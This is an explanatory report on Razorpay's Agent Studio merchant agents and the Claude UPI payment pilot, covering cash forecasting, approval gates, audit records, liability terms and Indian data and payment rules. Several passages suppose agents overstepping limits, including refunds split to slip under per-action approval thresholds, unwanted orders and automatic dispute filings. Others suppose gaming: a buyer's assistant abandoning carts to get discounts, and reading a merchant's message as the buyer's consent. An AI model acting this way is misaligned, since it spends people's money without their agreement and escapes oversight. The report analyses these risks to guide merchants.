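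Razorpay has not said whether the forecaster uses RazorpayX and payroll records automatically. Razorpay's *Privacy Policy* (2026) lists settlement, refund, chargeback and subscription records among the data Agent Studio handles, but not payroll or supplier bills. The policy gives only examples, so the agent may still have them. But it cannot warn about payroll without data on when wages are due, so a merchant should first check whether it has that data.

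### A seven-day example

For each day, the forecast starts from the previous day's closing balance:

*Closing balance = opening balance + settlements + other receipts − payroll − supplier payments − other payments*

Refunds and chargebacks do not appear separately because Razorpay normally deducts them from settlements, and subtracting them again would count them twice. If they exceed incoming sales, the merchant's balance with Razorpay can go negative. Razorpay says a payment company then recovers the difference from later settlements or directly from the merchant's bank account.

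The numbers below are invented. A shop starts Monday with ₹80,000 in the bank and makes its forecast that morning. Tuesday is a bank holiday, and Saturday is the second of the month.

| Day | Settlement | Money out | Closing balance |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Monday | ₹30,000 | ₹45,000 (stock) | ₹65,000 |
| Tuesday (holiday) | ₹0 | ₹90,000 (wages) | −₹25,000 |
| Wednesday | ₹70,000 | ₹8,000 (courier) | ₹37,000 |
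| Thursday | ₹55,000 | ₹5,000 (advertising) | ₹87,000 |
| Friday | ₹28,000 | ₹100,000 (stock) | ₹15,000 |
| Saturday | ₹0 | ₹0 | ₹15,000 |
| Sunday | ₹0 | ₹0 | ₹15,000 |

Wednesday's ₹70,000 comes from the previous weekend's sales. If Tuesday had not been a holiday, the money would have arrived that day, and the shop would have had ₹45,000 left after paying wages. The shop can still pay wages on the holiday because some bank transfers run all day, every day, according to RazorpayX's *What are the processing times for Payouts?*.

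Suppose the wages are six salaries of ₹15,000. The shop's ₹65,000 covers four of them, so two employees don't get paid on Tuesday. Razorpay says it queues payouts until the merchant adds money, and cancels any that wait more than three months. If the two salaries were queued, the employees would get their money a day late. But Razorpay's *Payouts Best Practices* warns developers that a payout sent by the merchant's own software fails unless the software asks for it to be queued. In that case, the employees would get their money only after somebody sent the payouts again.

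RazorpayX already has a simpler tool that alerts merchants when their balance falls below a fixed amount. With a limit of ₹50,000, the shop would get no alert on Monday, when it has ₹65,000. The alert would arrive on Tuesday, after some of the wages had gone out. A forecast would warn the shop at least a day earlier because it accounts for the wages and the holiday.

The earlier warning gives the shop time to arrange an early settlement. Razorpay's *Instant Settlements in India* (2026) lists a fee of 0.20–0.30% for on-demand settlement, which also works on bank holidays. Getting ₹25,000 on Tuesday would cost between ₹59 and ₹89, including 18% tax. In June, Razorpay calculated that paying 0.30% plus tax to get money one day sooner is equivalent to borrowing at about 129% a year. Early settlement is therefore a poor way to fund a business every day, but using it occasionally is a cheap way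 to avoid paying two people late. The merchant must first ask Razorpay's support team to activate the service, so a warning on the morning of payday may come too late.

The forecast must then subtract the ₹25,000 and the charge from Wednesday's settlement. Otherwise it would count the same money twice and make the rest of the week look safer than it is.

Razorpay has a financial interest in these warnings because it charges for early settlement. RAY, a separate assistant that Razorpay launched on WhatsApp in September, shows how it might present the offer. *Razorpay Launches a Conversational AI Account Manager 'RAY' on WhatsApp For Businesses* (2026), a press release carried by Business Standard, includes a sample message in which RAY warns that a bank holiday will delay ₹94,600 and offers to settle it immediately. Producing that message requires only a calendar and a list of pending settlements.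 A good forecaster would also check the merchant's bank balance, and would not suggest paying for early settlement if the balance already covered the week's bills.

### Why a range gives a better warning

The forecast is much less certain from Thursday onward. By Monday morning, the shop has already made the sales behind Monday's and Wednesday's settlements, so only late refunds or disputes can change those amounts much. But the ₹83,000 due on Thursday and Friday comes from sales it has not yet made.

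If this part of the forecast was wrong by no more than ₹25,000 in nine out of ten past weeks, the 90% range for Friday's closing balance would run from −₹10,000 to ₹40,000. A merchant who saw only the single figure of ₹15,000 might think the shop could safely pay its supplier, but the range shows that it could run out of money. If the errors follow a bell curve, the chance of a shortfall is about one in six.

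The owner could ask the supplier on Monday to accept part of the payment the following week, or wait until Wednesday and look at the sales again. Tuesday's shortfall needs action right away because it depends almost entirely on amounts the shop already knows. An agent that sends the same red alert for both shortfalls would hide this difference.

The agent should also leave a small margin above zero. Razorpay's *Balance Threshold* explains that payouts can fail because the balance in RazorpayX differs slightly from the balance at the bank. Other payouts fail because the recipient's bank is down, which no cash forecast can predict.

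### Dividing the work

A language model can help most before and after the calculation. Before it, the model can read a supplier's email, find the amount and due date, and recognise that a bill in the accounting program Tally is one the merchant has already scheduled in RazorpayX. Afterwards, it can explain the result: "You will be ₹25,000 short on Tuesday because the bank holiday delays your weekend sales." *AI Working Capital Optimizer Cash Flow Forecasting, Risk Scoring and Action Tool*, from the Institute of Chartered Accountants of India (ICAI), notes that managers using a similar tool benefit from seeing which overdue invoice or supplier payment is causing a shortfall, as well as its size.

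Ordinary software should do the arithmetic and apply the bank calendar. Current language models can add a column of seven numbers, but a fixed program costs less to run, gives the same answer every time and is easier to check. Razorpay warns in its terms that agents' outputs can vary from run to run, which is a problem for a bank balance, though not for the wording of an explanation.

A statistical model should predict future sales. It can learn from past records that a shop sells more at weekends or that customers return 6% of orders, and it can use its past errors to estimate the range of likely sales. A language model might add information missing from the sales history. For example, if the owner writes that a big promotion starts on Wednesday, the language model could pass that date to the statistical model as an input.

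Razorpay has not disclosed whether Claude, another model or a fixed formula produces the forecast balance. Nothing published links the forecast to Vulcan, Razorpay's own payments model, which Amazon says chooses the best route for each payment.

### Testing the forecast

There is no public evidence of the forecaster's accuracy. Razorpay has not published its average error, a record of missed shortfalls or a comparison with a simpler method. In its post answering questions about Agent Studio, Razorpay says it continuously tracks agents' results and errors, so it may have these figures.

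Merchants can test the forecasts themselves by comparing old ones with what later appeared in the bank. Razorpay's terms let them export a record of each run, including its inputs and outputs, which Razorpay keeps for at least 12 months. A merchant who has just installed the agent could ask for forecasts of past weeks, but each must use only the information available at the time. If a forecast dated Monday includes a refund the shop made that Thursday, it will look more accurate than it could have been.

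The merchant should measure the error separately for one, three and seven days ahead, since the first few days are much easier to predict. The forecast also needs to beat a simple spreadsheet that adds known settlements to the average sales for each weekday and subtracts known bills. If the spreadsheet is just as accurate, the agent may still save time, but it doesn't improve the forecast. When the agent gives 90% ranges, about nine in ten actual balances should fall inside them.

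Shortfalls need a separate count because they are rare. Suppose a shop runs short on six days out of 182. An agent that never sends a warning would be right on 97% of days but useless. Most owners would prefer an agent that sends ten warnings and catches five of the six shortfalls, but it would also be right on 97% of days, because its five false alarms and one miss add up to six errors.

A careless test can also count a successful warning as a false alarm. If the shop settles ₹25,000 early because of the agent's warning, it never runs short, so the merchant should work out what the balance would have been without the early settlement. The test should also cover several months, because 12 weeks include only about three monthly paydays and may miss a festival such as Diwali, when sales and stock purchases both rise.

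### The daily settlement summary

Settlement Insights, the agent that produces the daily WhatsApp summary, is simpler than the forecaster. It reports transfers instead of predicting the bank balance, so it doesn't need data on payroll or supplier bills.

The summary is also much easier to check. If it lists a settlement of ₹30,000, the owner can look for that amount in the bank account. A missing transfer may mean the account details are wrong or the bank has frozen the account, and the owner can find out the same day. The forecaster depends on this check too, because a failed settlement that nobody notices would make every later balance in its forecast too high.

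## Who approves actions, sees the data and bears the losses

The July 2026 Agent Studio terms are a contract between the merchant and Razorpay Software Limited, one of several companies in the Razorpay group. Razorpay discloses in the terms that this company supplies only software and has no licence to operate a payment system or a bank. The merchant's payments stay under separate agreements with the companies that handle them. A complaint about an agent therefore falls under the Agent Studio terms, which leave most of the risk with the merchant.

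### Setting an approval gate

Razorpay divides payment-related actions into three classes: read, communications and transactional. The transactional class includes refunds, dispute responses, subscription retries and changes to records in a connected system.

An approval gate can cover a whole class of actions or only those above a threshold. For example, a shop might require approval for messages to more than 50 people and for transactional actions over ₹5,000.

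| Proposed action | Class | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Look up yesterday's refunds | Read | Runs |
| Remind one customer to pay | Communications | Runs |
| Message 200 customers about a sale | Communications | Waits for approval |
| Contest a ₹2,000 chargeback | Transactional | Runs |
| Contest a ₹50,000 chargeback | Transactional | Waits for approval |

This kind of threshold applies to each action separately. An agent with permission to make refunds could pay out ₹60,000 in 30 refunds of ₹2,000 without anyone's approval. Razorpay's terms allow for other kinds of threshold, so a merchant should ask whether it can set a limit on the daily total.

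It is also unclear how Razorpay classifies some actions. When the cart agent sends a payment link with 10% off, the message is a communications action, but the discount costs the shop money, which could make it transactional. A merchant who requires approval only for transactional actions should first test whether a discounted link needs approval.

If the merchant sets no gate, Razorpay's default classification applies. According to the terms, these defaults are in the Agent Studio documentation, but Razorpay does not list them on its product page, and no other public copy is known. Merchants may be able to see them after signing in, and should check, because under the terms they are responsible for choosing suitable settings.

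In its spring Q&A post on Agent Studio, Razorpay promised that no agent would take an irreversible action without the merchant's explicit approval, and that large transfers and deletions would need double confirmation. These protections would be a sensible minimum for every merchant, but Razorpay did not repeat the promise in its terms or define "irreversible". In the same post, it described the dispute agent submitting responses by itself, even though a merchant may be unable to undo a bad response once the bank has ruled. Razorpay either doesn't consider a dispute response irreversible or treats the permissions a merchant grants at installation as approval.

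Razorpay must notify merchants of changes to an agent that are likely to materially affect their business. A merchant who removed an approval step after a month of good drafts should consider restoring it when such a notice arrives.

### The audit record

Razorpay records what triggered each run, the agent's version, the systems it accessed, the model, the inputs and output, the actions taken and the result. The record also identifies any staff member who started the run. Razorpay promises that it can add entries but not alter old ones, and that cryptographic time stamps will protect the record.

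Razorpay must keep records of most runs, including cart calls, for at least 12 months, and records of actions on financial data, such as refunds and dispute responses, for at least ten years. It may charge for large or frequent exports of these records. A shop that expects complaints about calls would need to save its own copies within 12 months of a call to be sure of having them.

The inputs are probably the most useful part of the record. If an agent reports that a parcel arrived when it did not, the inputs should show whether the courier's data were wrong or the model misread them. Razorpay wrote in spring that merchants could also see "why" an agent acted, but the July terms do not list reasons as part of the record. Even if the agent writes an explanation, it may not match how the model reached its choice.

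The audit, security and indemnity provisions do not cover features that Razorpay labels "beta", "preview" or "early access", except in some cases of gross negligence or wilful misconduct. In spring, Razorpay applied the "early access" label to all of Agent Studio. If that label still applies, a merchant may have no contractual right to the audit record, so it is worth getting written confirmation of each agent's status.

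### Comparing the spring post with the July terms

Razorpay wrote the spring post between 12 March and 9 May, while it was offering trials to early partners, so some differences between the post and the July terms could reflect changes to the product. The terms replace earlier "representations" about the service, so a merchant would find it hard to enforce a promise that appears only in the post. Razorpay is not known to have publicly explained the differences.

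| Subject | Spring post | July terms | How they compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning off an agent | Immediate, with one tap | A run in progress continues to the end | Conflict for current runs |
| Location of data | Merchant data "never leaves Razorpay's systems" | Data may go to outside model providers, including abroad | Contradiction |
| Sharing of data | No sharing with third parties outside the merchant's connectors | Sharing with listed subcontractors; use by affiliates for marketing services | Contradiction on sharing |
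| Consent to contact | Razorpay verifies it first | The merchant must obtain and maintain it | Compatible, with different scope |
| Irreversible actions | Always need approval | The merchant's gates or Razorpay's defaults apply | Promise missing from the terms |

The tap may well take effect immediately if it only prevents new runs, but most merchants would expect it to stop current runs too. Suppose the cart agent is sending a wrong discount code to 1,000 customers, and the owner notices after 50 messages. If the whole list is one run, the other 950 messages will still go out, but if each customer has a separate run, only those in progress will finish. Razorpay hasn't explained which design it uses. For a single large run, requiring approval above a set number of recipients would let the owner check the code before the first message.

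Razorpay says in its July privacy policy that a run in progress "may be cancelled using the controls the Product provides". Razorpay describes such a control for Slash, its coding agents, but not for the payment agents. Disconnecting a connector in Razorpay's dashboard does not stop a run in progress. The policy overrides the terms only on data protection, so it doesn't clearly give merchants a right to cancel.

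The contradiction about where data is kept is harder to explain. Razorpay may have changed its system between spring and July, but even the spring post described voice calls using ElevenLabs, which would normally need to receive the words it speaks. Razorpay may have meant that only the agents' software and stored records stayed on its servers, as in the SDK's standard set-up, but merchants would not guess this from "never leaves". The terms permit transfers abroad, but they don't show that every agent makes them.

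Mathur made a similarly broad claim about financial data in the ANI interview that The Tribune carried on launch day, saying "the agent never sees any of that information". He may have meant shoppers' card details and PINs. The merchant agents need to see payments, refunds and settlements to do their work.

Razorpay keeps a register of its outside model providers, the data each one receives and the region where it processes that data. No public copy is known, so a merchant should ask for the register before connecting customer records. Razorpay also requires providers, "where applicable", not to train their models on merchants' data "other than as permitted", so a merchant should also ask what is permitted.

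The two accounts of consent can both be true, because Razorpay checks the shop's own records. But the terms do not commit Razorpay to running this check. If an agent calls someone who has opted out, the merchant is still responsible for complying with the telecom rules.

### Responsibility for customers' data

India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 assigns duties according to who decides how to use personal data. One Law Street's *The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023* (2023) defines a data fiduciary as whoever determines the purpose and means of processing, a data processor as whoever handles the data on the fiduciary's behalf, and a data principal as the person the data describe.

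The merchant is the fiduciary for customers' data in Agent Studio, and Razorpay Software is the processor. Razorpay Software is the fiduciary for the names, phone numbers and sign-in records of the merchant's staff. According to Razorpay's *Privacy Notice*, another group company, Razorpay Payments Private Limited, is the fiduciary for data it collects when shoppers pay. It may share that data with affiliates, including Razorpay Software.

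This division could confuse customers. Suppose someone who abandoned their purchase of the ₹2,000 headphones wants the recording of the agent's call deleted. They have to ask the shop, and if they write to Razorpay Software, it will normally refer them to the shop. If they had bought the headphones, they would send a request about the payment data to Razorpay Payments.

The shop can't use its contract to pass these duties to Razorpay. Section 8 of the Act, as reproduced in Indian Kanoon's *Section 8 in The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023* (2023), makes a fiduciary responsible for its processor's work "irrespective of any agreement to the contrary". A shop could therefore face a penalty for a security failure at Razorpay. The maximum is ₹250 crore (₹2.5 billion), and the fiduciary can recover the money through its contract with the processor, according to a government website, NeGD's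 *The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023* (2023). A small shop is unlikely to face a penalty near that size, but it could recover very little from Razorpay, which generally limits its liability to one month's fees.

The terms let Razorpay and its affiliates use merchants' and customers' data to offer insights and marketing services, including on outside platforms. This also fits poorly with Razorpay's role as processor, because it is arguably choosing its own purpose for the data, as a fiduciary does. Razorpay treats the merchant's acceptance of the terms as an instruction to use the data this way. It is unclear whether the Data Protection Board, India's new regulator, would agree. Merchants should ask whether Razorpay could use their customer data to help a competitor advertise.

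Razorpay also bars merchants from using agents to process children's data unless this is strictly necessary and they have the required consent. India Briefing's *DPDP Order 2026 Clarifies Consent and Data Audit Requirements in India* (2026) covers a government order that clarified the consent rules for children. A shop popular with teenagers could find Razorpay's rule hard to follow, because a cart agent may not detect that a shopper who left headphones in the cart is 15.

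Most of the Act's duties have not yet begun. According to the official text from India Code, the government is bringing the Act into force in three stages:

- **13 November 2025:** the definitions and the provisions setting up the Data Protection Board.
- **13 November 2026:** registration of consent managers, which are services through which people can manage their consent.
- **13 May 2027:** most other duties, including those in section 8.

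The last date had not changed as of November 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *India's DPDP Rules Put Ransomware Attacks Under The Scanner* (2026). Until that date, merchants remain subject to the 2011 rules on sensitive personal data, which the Act will replace, according to Nishith Desai Associates' *India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023*. When Razorpay wrote in spring that its systems adhered to the Act, most of the duties were still a year from taking effect. The obligations in Razorpay's own contract apply from the time a merchant accepts it.

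### Storing payment data in India

In 2018, the Reserve Bank of India told payment system operators to store payment data only in India. Its *Storage of Payment System Data* explains that this data includes customers' names, phone numbers and email addresses, as well as transaction references and amounts.

Operators may process payments abroad, but they must delete the foreign copy within 24 hours or one business day, whichever comes first. They cannot keep it longer to prepare for a possible customer dispute, but they can retrieve the data from India if one arises.

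Razorpay promises to store data from RBI-regulated sources in India. It can still use a model abroad if no copy stays there. Suppose the Dispute Responder sends a foreign model the customer's name, the payment reference and the amount. If the RBI's rule applies, a provider that kept its request logs for 30 days would exceed the rule's time limit. Razorpay's terms set no deadline for deleting foreign copies.

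The rule may not cover these requests, because it applies to vendors that authorised operators engage to provide payment services, whereas merchants engage Razorpay Software to provide software. But the payment data may come from an authorised operator, and the RBI holds that operator responsible for its storage. Under Razorpay's terms, merchants that have data-localisation duties must decide for themselves whether Agent Studio is suitable, which is difficult without the register of providers.

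The promise to store data in India does not cover everything an agent handles. An address from Shopify does not come from an RBI-regulated source, and a recording of a sales call probably doesn't either, so Razorpay could store both abroad.

Razorpay wrote in the spring post that Agent Studio "inherits" the company's SOC 2 certification, which concerns security controls, and its compliance with PCI DSS, the card industry's security standard. Auditors assess particular systems, so an earlier audit of a payment system may not cover a new AI service. Under the July terms, merchants can ask for the latest audit reports and check whether they cover Agent Studio.

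### A ₹50,000 mistake

Suppose a shop sells a television for ₹50,000, and the customer disputes the payment, saying the television never arrived. The courier has a signed delivery record, but the agent attaches the record for a different order. The bank sides with the customer, and the shop loses ₹50,000 that the correct record would have saved.

To recover anything, the shop would first have to show that Razorpay was at fault. Its best argument is that Razorpay promises to provide the service with "reasonable skill and care". But Razorpay disclaims liability for outputs based on data from connected systems, and almost every dispute response is based on such data. It also accepts no liability for losses from relying on unverified outputs, which would cover a response that the agent submitted automatically. If the owner had approved the draft, Razorpay could argue that the owner should have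 noticed the wrong order number.

Razorpay also excludes liability for lost revenue and profits, so it could classify the ₹50,000 as lost revenue and pay nothing. The shop could argue that the loss was direct, because it had already made the sale and received the money. The wording of the terms allows both arguments.

Even if the shop won on both points, Razorpay would owe it no more than the agent fees the shop had paid in the month before the mistake. The prices below are hypothetical.

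| Shop's arrangement | Fees paid in the previous month | Most Razorpay would owe | Least the shop would lose |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ₹5,000 monthly subscription | ₹5,000 | ₹5,000 | ₹45,000 |
| ₹100 per dispute, eight disputes | ₹800 | ₹800 | ₹49,200 |
| Free trial | ₹0 | ₹0 | ₹50,000 |

The limit applies to all claims together, so ten mistakes would not entitle the shop to ten months' fees. Payment processing fees do not count toward the limit, even if they are much larger, because they fall under a separate agreement. A new paying customer could have a limit of zero, since Razorpay invoices monthly and counts only fees already paid.

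Business software contracts often set the limit at 12 months' fees. For the shop with the ₹5,000 monthly subscription, that would be ₹60,000, enough to cover the television.

The limit does not apply to fraud or to liability that Razorpay cannot legally restrict. An agent's mistake is unlikely to count as fraud. The shop could challenge a limit of zero as unenforceable, but only in the Bengaluru courts, and the legal costs could easily exceed ₹50,000.

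The mistake could also expose the shop to another claim, because the wrong delivery record contains a different customer's name and address. The merchant agrees to indemnify Razorpay (cover its losses and legal costs) against third-party claims arising from customer data the merchant provided. If the other customer sued Razorpay, Razorpay could ask the shop to pay. The terms set no limit on the merchant's liability and don't require Razorpay to indemnify the merchant in return.

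The contract's limit on liability is hard to reconcile with Razorpay's statement in spring that each agent's provider is "accountable for the logic and outcomes of their agent". If Razorpay provides the Dispute Responder, it would be accountable for the lost ₹50,000 according to that statement, but under the contract it would owe at most one month's fees. Razorpay may have meant that providers are accountable to its marketplace, where it can remove a bad agent to protect future customers, but this would not compensate the shop.

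A merchant might not have a better remedy when using a partner's agent. Razorpay handles the commercial relationship with partners such as ElevenLabs, and merchants do not need their own contracts with them. This makes an agent easier to set up, but the merchant may have no contract under which to claim against the partner.

Since the shop bears nearly all of the loss, it should decide which actions need approval based on what a mistake would cost. If checking a draft costs ₹25 in staff time and prevents a wrongful loss in one dispute out of 100, the check pays for itself on disputes above ₹2,500. If it prevents only one in 1,000, the threshold is ₹25,000. The television response is worth checking in both cases, provided the owner approves it within Razorpay's deadline of three business days.

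## How the merchant agents relate to the UPI pilot inside Claude

Nearly three weeks before it announced Agent Studio, Razorpay showed an assistant that works for the buyer. On 20 February 2026, at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, Razorpay and NPCI demonstrated Claude ordering food and groceries and paying by UPI. In the pilot, a small group of users could order restaurant meals from Zomato and Swiggy and groceries from Zepto.

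Razorpay presents the pilot and the merchant agents as parts of one strategy. It is not known to have published anything showing that the merchant agents can also charge buyers, though a merchant could easily conclude that they can.

### One dinner order

Before Claude can pay for anything, the buyer has to reserve money for one merchant using a UPI feature called UPI Reserve Pay. Suppose a buyer reserves ₹3,000 for Swiggy and approves this with their UPI PIN. The money stays in their bank account, but they can't spend it elsewhere while the reservation lasts. Razorpay's *UPI Reserve Pay* explains that the merchant can then debit the exact price of each order without the buyer entering their PIN again.

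The buyer next tells Claude what they want, such as dinner for two under ₹1,000 from a highly rated Italian restaurant (Razorpay, 2026). Claude searches Swiggy, can take past preferences into account, and fills the cart. If it finds a pasta dinner for ₹940 and the buyer confirms, Swiggy requests ₹940 through Razorpay from the buyer's bank, which pays it from the reserved money. The remaining ₹2,060 is available for later Swiggy orders.

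The bank must notify the customer of every debit, according to *NPCI Circulars*, an AI-generated index of NPCI's rules. The buyer's UPI app shows how much of the reserved money is left. Razorpay says the conversation can end with "It's on the way", but it has not described an itemised receipt, so the buyer may have to look for one in Swiggy's app.

It is unclear whether Claude always asks before it orders. Razorpay mentions "a single confirmation" in an example about samosas and tea for an office, but not in the dinner example or in one about a Diet Coke and crisps from Zepto. UPI doesn't require confirmation for each order, because the buyer has already approved the whole ₹3,000. Whether Claude asks therefore depends on how Razorpay and Anthropic built the pilot, and neither is known to have promised that it will ask every time.

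In a blog post about the pilot, Razorpay (2026) wrote that AI can "act decisively, but never independently of the user's intent". A spending limit cannot guarantee this. If Claude misread the request and ordered dinner for six, the reserved funds would cover the ₹2,820 bill. Mathur also called the payments "reversible", but revoking the reservation only stops later debits. A refund for a meal the restaurant has already cooked would depend on Swiggy.

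### Conflicting reports about limits and merchants

Reserve Pay lets a customer reserve up to ₹10,000 for up to 90 days, with only one active reservation per merchant. A customer who reserved the maximum with all three companies in the pilot would tie up ₹30,000.

Press reports gave a higher figure. Two days before the launch, Patil (2026) wrote in *NPCI, Anthropic test AI-driven shopping pilot using UPI payments* that Claude could make transactions of up to ₹15,000. Razorpay's release says the pilot runs on Reserve Pay, and *UPI Reserve Pay*, by Pine Labs, another Indian payments company, also gives the maximum as ₹10,000. The ₹10,000 figure is the better one, although Razorpay has not published the pilot's own settings.

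The ₹15,000 probably comes from UPI Circle, a separate feature that lets an account holder authorize someone else to pay from their account. NPCI launched it in 2024 with limits of ₹15,000 a month and ₹5,000 per payment for people who can pay without the account holder's PIN, according to its *RBI Governor Launches Key Digital Payment Initiatives at Global Fintech Festival 2024* (2024). In October 2025, NPCI extended UPI Circle to devices and software with the same limits. So even under UPI Circle, Claude couldn't make a single payment of ₹15,000. The two features are easy to confuse because the October 2025 ChatGPT pilot was supposed to use both, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *UPI Meets ChatGPT in India’s Agentic Payments Pilot*.

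With Reserve Pay, the merchant requests a debit from money that the buyer has set aside for it. With UPI Circle, the software starts the payment itself, and the buyer doesn't have to reserve money with each shop. This would suit an assistant that compares many sellers. Khaitan & Co's *Enabling Agentic Payments on UPI Rails* (2025) lists the safeguards:

- The software can pay only merchants in India.
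- It can spend no more than ₹5,000 in the first 24 hours.
- The buyer can link at most five devices or programs.
- The bank must check the identity of the device and the user before each debit.

NPCI must also approve the devices and software, and Dubey wrote in *UPI on Internet of Things* that it was still unclear which would qualify.

Reports also disagreed about the merchants. Patil expected BigBasket, Zomato and Swiggy Instamart (Swiggy's grocery service), but noted that details of the merchants were not yet available. Razorpay's own release, which came later and is the more reliable source, named Zomato, Swiggy and Zepto. BigBasket had appeared in Razorpay's ChatGPT demonstration, which may explain the mistake.

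### The pilot's status in late 2026

*Razorpay, NPCI launch Agentic Payments on Anthropic's Claude* (Das, 2026) has a headline saying that the three merchants "Go Live", but the article describes a pilot with a limited user base. Razorpay invited people to sign up for early access and gave no date for a wider release. As of early December 2026, it is not known to have announced that it has opened the pilot to the public or ended it.

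NPCI has meanwhile worked on a general standard for AI payments, the Unified Agentic Protocol. Deccan Chronicle's *India Preparing Framework to Let AI Agents Make Small UPI Payments* (2026), a Reuters story, reported on 1 September that the protocol would let agents make small payments without approval for each one. NPCI planned to launch it on 10 September at a conference in Mumbai, but told the industry late the evening before that it was on hold. According to Business Standard's *UPI's AI protocol temporarily on hold as NPCI builds safeguards* (2026), NPCI needed RBI clearance and expected to spend the next few months resolving concerns about user protection and liability.

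The delay doesn't necessarily affect the pilot, because Reserve Pay already exists. But Razorpay would be taking a risk if it opened the pilot to everyone while the RBI was still considering the rules. According to *India prepares agentic payments rollout on UPI network* (Apetrei, 2026), the new protocol would build on Reserve Pay and UPI Circle, and NPCI might change the limits on the size and duration of reservations for AI payments.

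Razorpay lists only four UPI apps that support Reserve Pay: BHIM, INDMoney, Navi and Paytm. The list leaves out PhonePe and Google Pay, which together handle more than 80% of UPI transactions, according to The Next Web's *India's payments chief says AI will drive UPI* (2026). BHIM, NPCI's own app, handles about 1%. If Razorpay's list is up to date, most people who wanted to buy through Claude would first have to set up a different payment app.

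### Comparing the two kinds of agent

| | Buyer's assistant in the Claude pilot | Merchant's agent in Agent Studio |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it serves | The buyer | The merchant |
| What it may decide | Which products to suggest and put in the cart | Whom to contact, which approved discount to offer, which evidence to send |
| Who authorises the debit | The buyer, with a PIN, when reserving the money | The buyer, for each payment link or when setting up a subscription mandate |
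| Main limit | The amount reserved for that merchant | The merchant's ceilings and approval gates |
| Companies behind it | Anthropic, Razorpay, NPCI and the buyer's bank | Razorpay Software Limited, its partners and model providers |
| Main rules | NPCI's rules for Reserve Pay and the RBI's rules on payments | The Agent Studio terms, telecom rules and data protection law |

The merchant agents extend the pilot only commercially. Razorpay used Anthropic's technology for both, and a merchant that sells through Claude is an obvious customer for agents that handle disputes or forecast cash. But a buyer who reserves ₹3,000 for Swiggy is agreeing to pay for what they order, and the cart agent has no order to charge for. There is no evidence that any merchant agent can debit reserved money.

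It would probably be easy for Razorpay to give the cart agent a tool for charging reserved money. Under Reserve Pay, the merchant requests the debit, so a merchant that accepts it already has the technical means to charge that money. With this tool, the agent could take money from someone who had only looked at a product. If Razorpay adds the tool, its software should reject any debit that doesn't match an order the buyer has confirmed.

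In November 2026, Razorpay added payments to a WhatsApp agent that Meta makes for small businesses, so that customers can buy within the conversation, according to Radar Digital's *Razorpay integrates payments into Meta's AI on WhatsApp*. This agent is not part of Agent Studio or the Claude pilot.

### When the two agents meet

No published account describes a buyer's assistant and one of Razorpay's merchant agents handling the same purchase. This could happen if the pilot expanded to the shop that sells the ₹2,000 headphones and that shop used the cart agent.

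AI agents often struggle to choose payment options and fill in fields on websites designed for people, according to Hindustan Times' *As AI agents go shopping, Cashfree wants to link intent and payments* (2026). If Claude is buying headphones for someone and stops at a shop's checkout after entering the buyer's phone number, it may have failed to get through the page, or it may have found the same pair for less elsewhere.

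The shop's agent has a record of an open checkout and no payment, so it calls the buyer to ask why they left. This is the agent's most valuable question, but the buyer may not know that Claude visited the shop, in which case they couldn't answer it. If Claude opens checkouts at five shops that all use the agent, the buyer could get five calls. It is also doubtful that a phone number typed by software shows that the buyer agreed to any of them.

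Suppose the buyer is interested anyway, and the shop's agent offers 10% off and sends a payment link for ₹1,800. The buyer can pay through the link with a PIN, or tell Claude to accept the offer. If they choose Claude and have reserved enough money with the shop, the shop can debit ₹1,800 without a PIN. The shop's agent has still only supplied the discount, because the buyer decided to buy and had already authorised the reservation. But if the buyer uses the link while Claude is retrying the original order, they could buy two pairs of headphones. The shop should check for a recent matching order before it accepts a second payment.

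The shop could lose more if Claude handled the cart agent's messages itself. A buyer's assistant that looks for the lowest price might abandon every cart on purpose and wait for the discount. Some people already do this, but they have to remember to come back, whereas software can do it for every purchase. In the earlier example, each of these sales would earn the shop ₹400 instead of the ₹600 it earns at full price. The shop could protect itself by offering each customer the discount only once.

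A different risk for the buyer is that Claude could mistake words in a message from the shop's agent, such as "order confirmed, please proceed", for the buyer's own consent. With an ordinary payment link, the buyer would catch the mistake when asked for a PIN, but with Reserve Pay they might discover it only after the debit.

### When a buyer denies the purchase

Suppose the buyer tells the bank that they never authorised the ₹940 debit for dinner. The bank's records show that the buyer's PIN approved a ₹3,000 reservation for Swiggy and that Swiggy later debited ₹940. Swiggy can show that it received and delivered an order, but neither its records nor the bank's prove that the buyer asked for this dinner.

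The best evidence in a dispute would be the conversation in Claude, including the buyer's request, the meal and price Claude proposed, and the buyer's reply. It would need a time and an order number to link it to the debit. Neither Razorpay nor Anthropic is known to have explained who would keep this record, for how long, or whether a bank could obtain it. In June, NPCI's chief executive, Dilip Asbe, said that when an AI payment goes wrong, it should be possible to trace what the user had asked for and agreed to, according to The Next Web. His comment suggests that the industry can't yet assume such records will be available.

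The missing record could also hurt the merchant. If the bank raises a chargeback, the merchant or its dispute agent can submit the reservation and the proof of delivery, but it can't submit a conversation it never received.

India has no known rule in force that specifically covers who pays for an AI agent's mistake. For UPI Circle, Dubey writes that the account holder remains liable, and expects disputes over whether software exceeded its permission. But the pilot uses Reserve Pay, so a bank would have to apply the RBI's general rules for unauthorised electronic transactions.

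These rules are about to change. The instructions in force in December 2026 date from 2017, according to the Reserve Bank of India's *RBI Issues Draft Amendment Directions* (2026). The RBI issued their replacements on 24 June 2026, and these apply to transactions from 1 January 2027, including orders that Claude places.

Under either set of rules, much depends on whether the purchase was unauthorised. A buyer has a strong claim if a thief got into their Claude account and ordered the food, but no good claim if they confirmed the order and forgot about it. The case is harder if Claude orders dinner for six instead of two. The buyer approved the reservation and asked for dinner but never agreed to that order, so the bank could reasonably argue either side.

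The RBI wrote a separate version of the new rules for each type of bank. Under the version for regional rural banks, the Reserve Bank of India's *Regional Rural Banks* directions (2026), the bank must prove that the customer is liable. Customers owe nothing for an unauthorised transaction caused by a fault elsewhere in the system, such as at a payment company or app provider, if they report it within five calendar days. After that, their liability depends on the bank's policy. The bank must resolve complaints about domestic payments within 45 days. The version for commercial banks takes effect on the same date, according to Economic Laws Practice's *RBI Tightens Customer Protection Framework for Fraudulent Electronic Banking Transactions* (2026).

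A technical error at Razorpay would fit the five-day rule well. An error by Claude might also fit, because the RBI's list of companies is open-ended, but the bank could argue that the buyer chose to let Claude spend the money.

The bank could also accuse the buyer of negligence, which includes giving a PIN or password to another person. Reserving money for orders through Claude shouldn't count, because the buyer enters the PIN in a UPI app, but typing the PIN into the chat would be much harder to defend.

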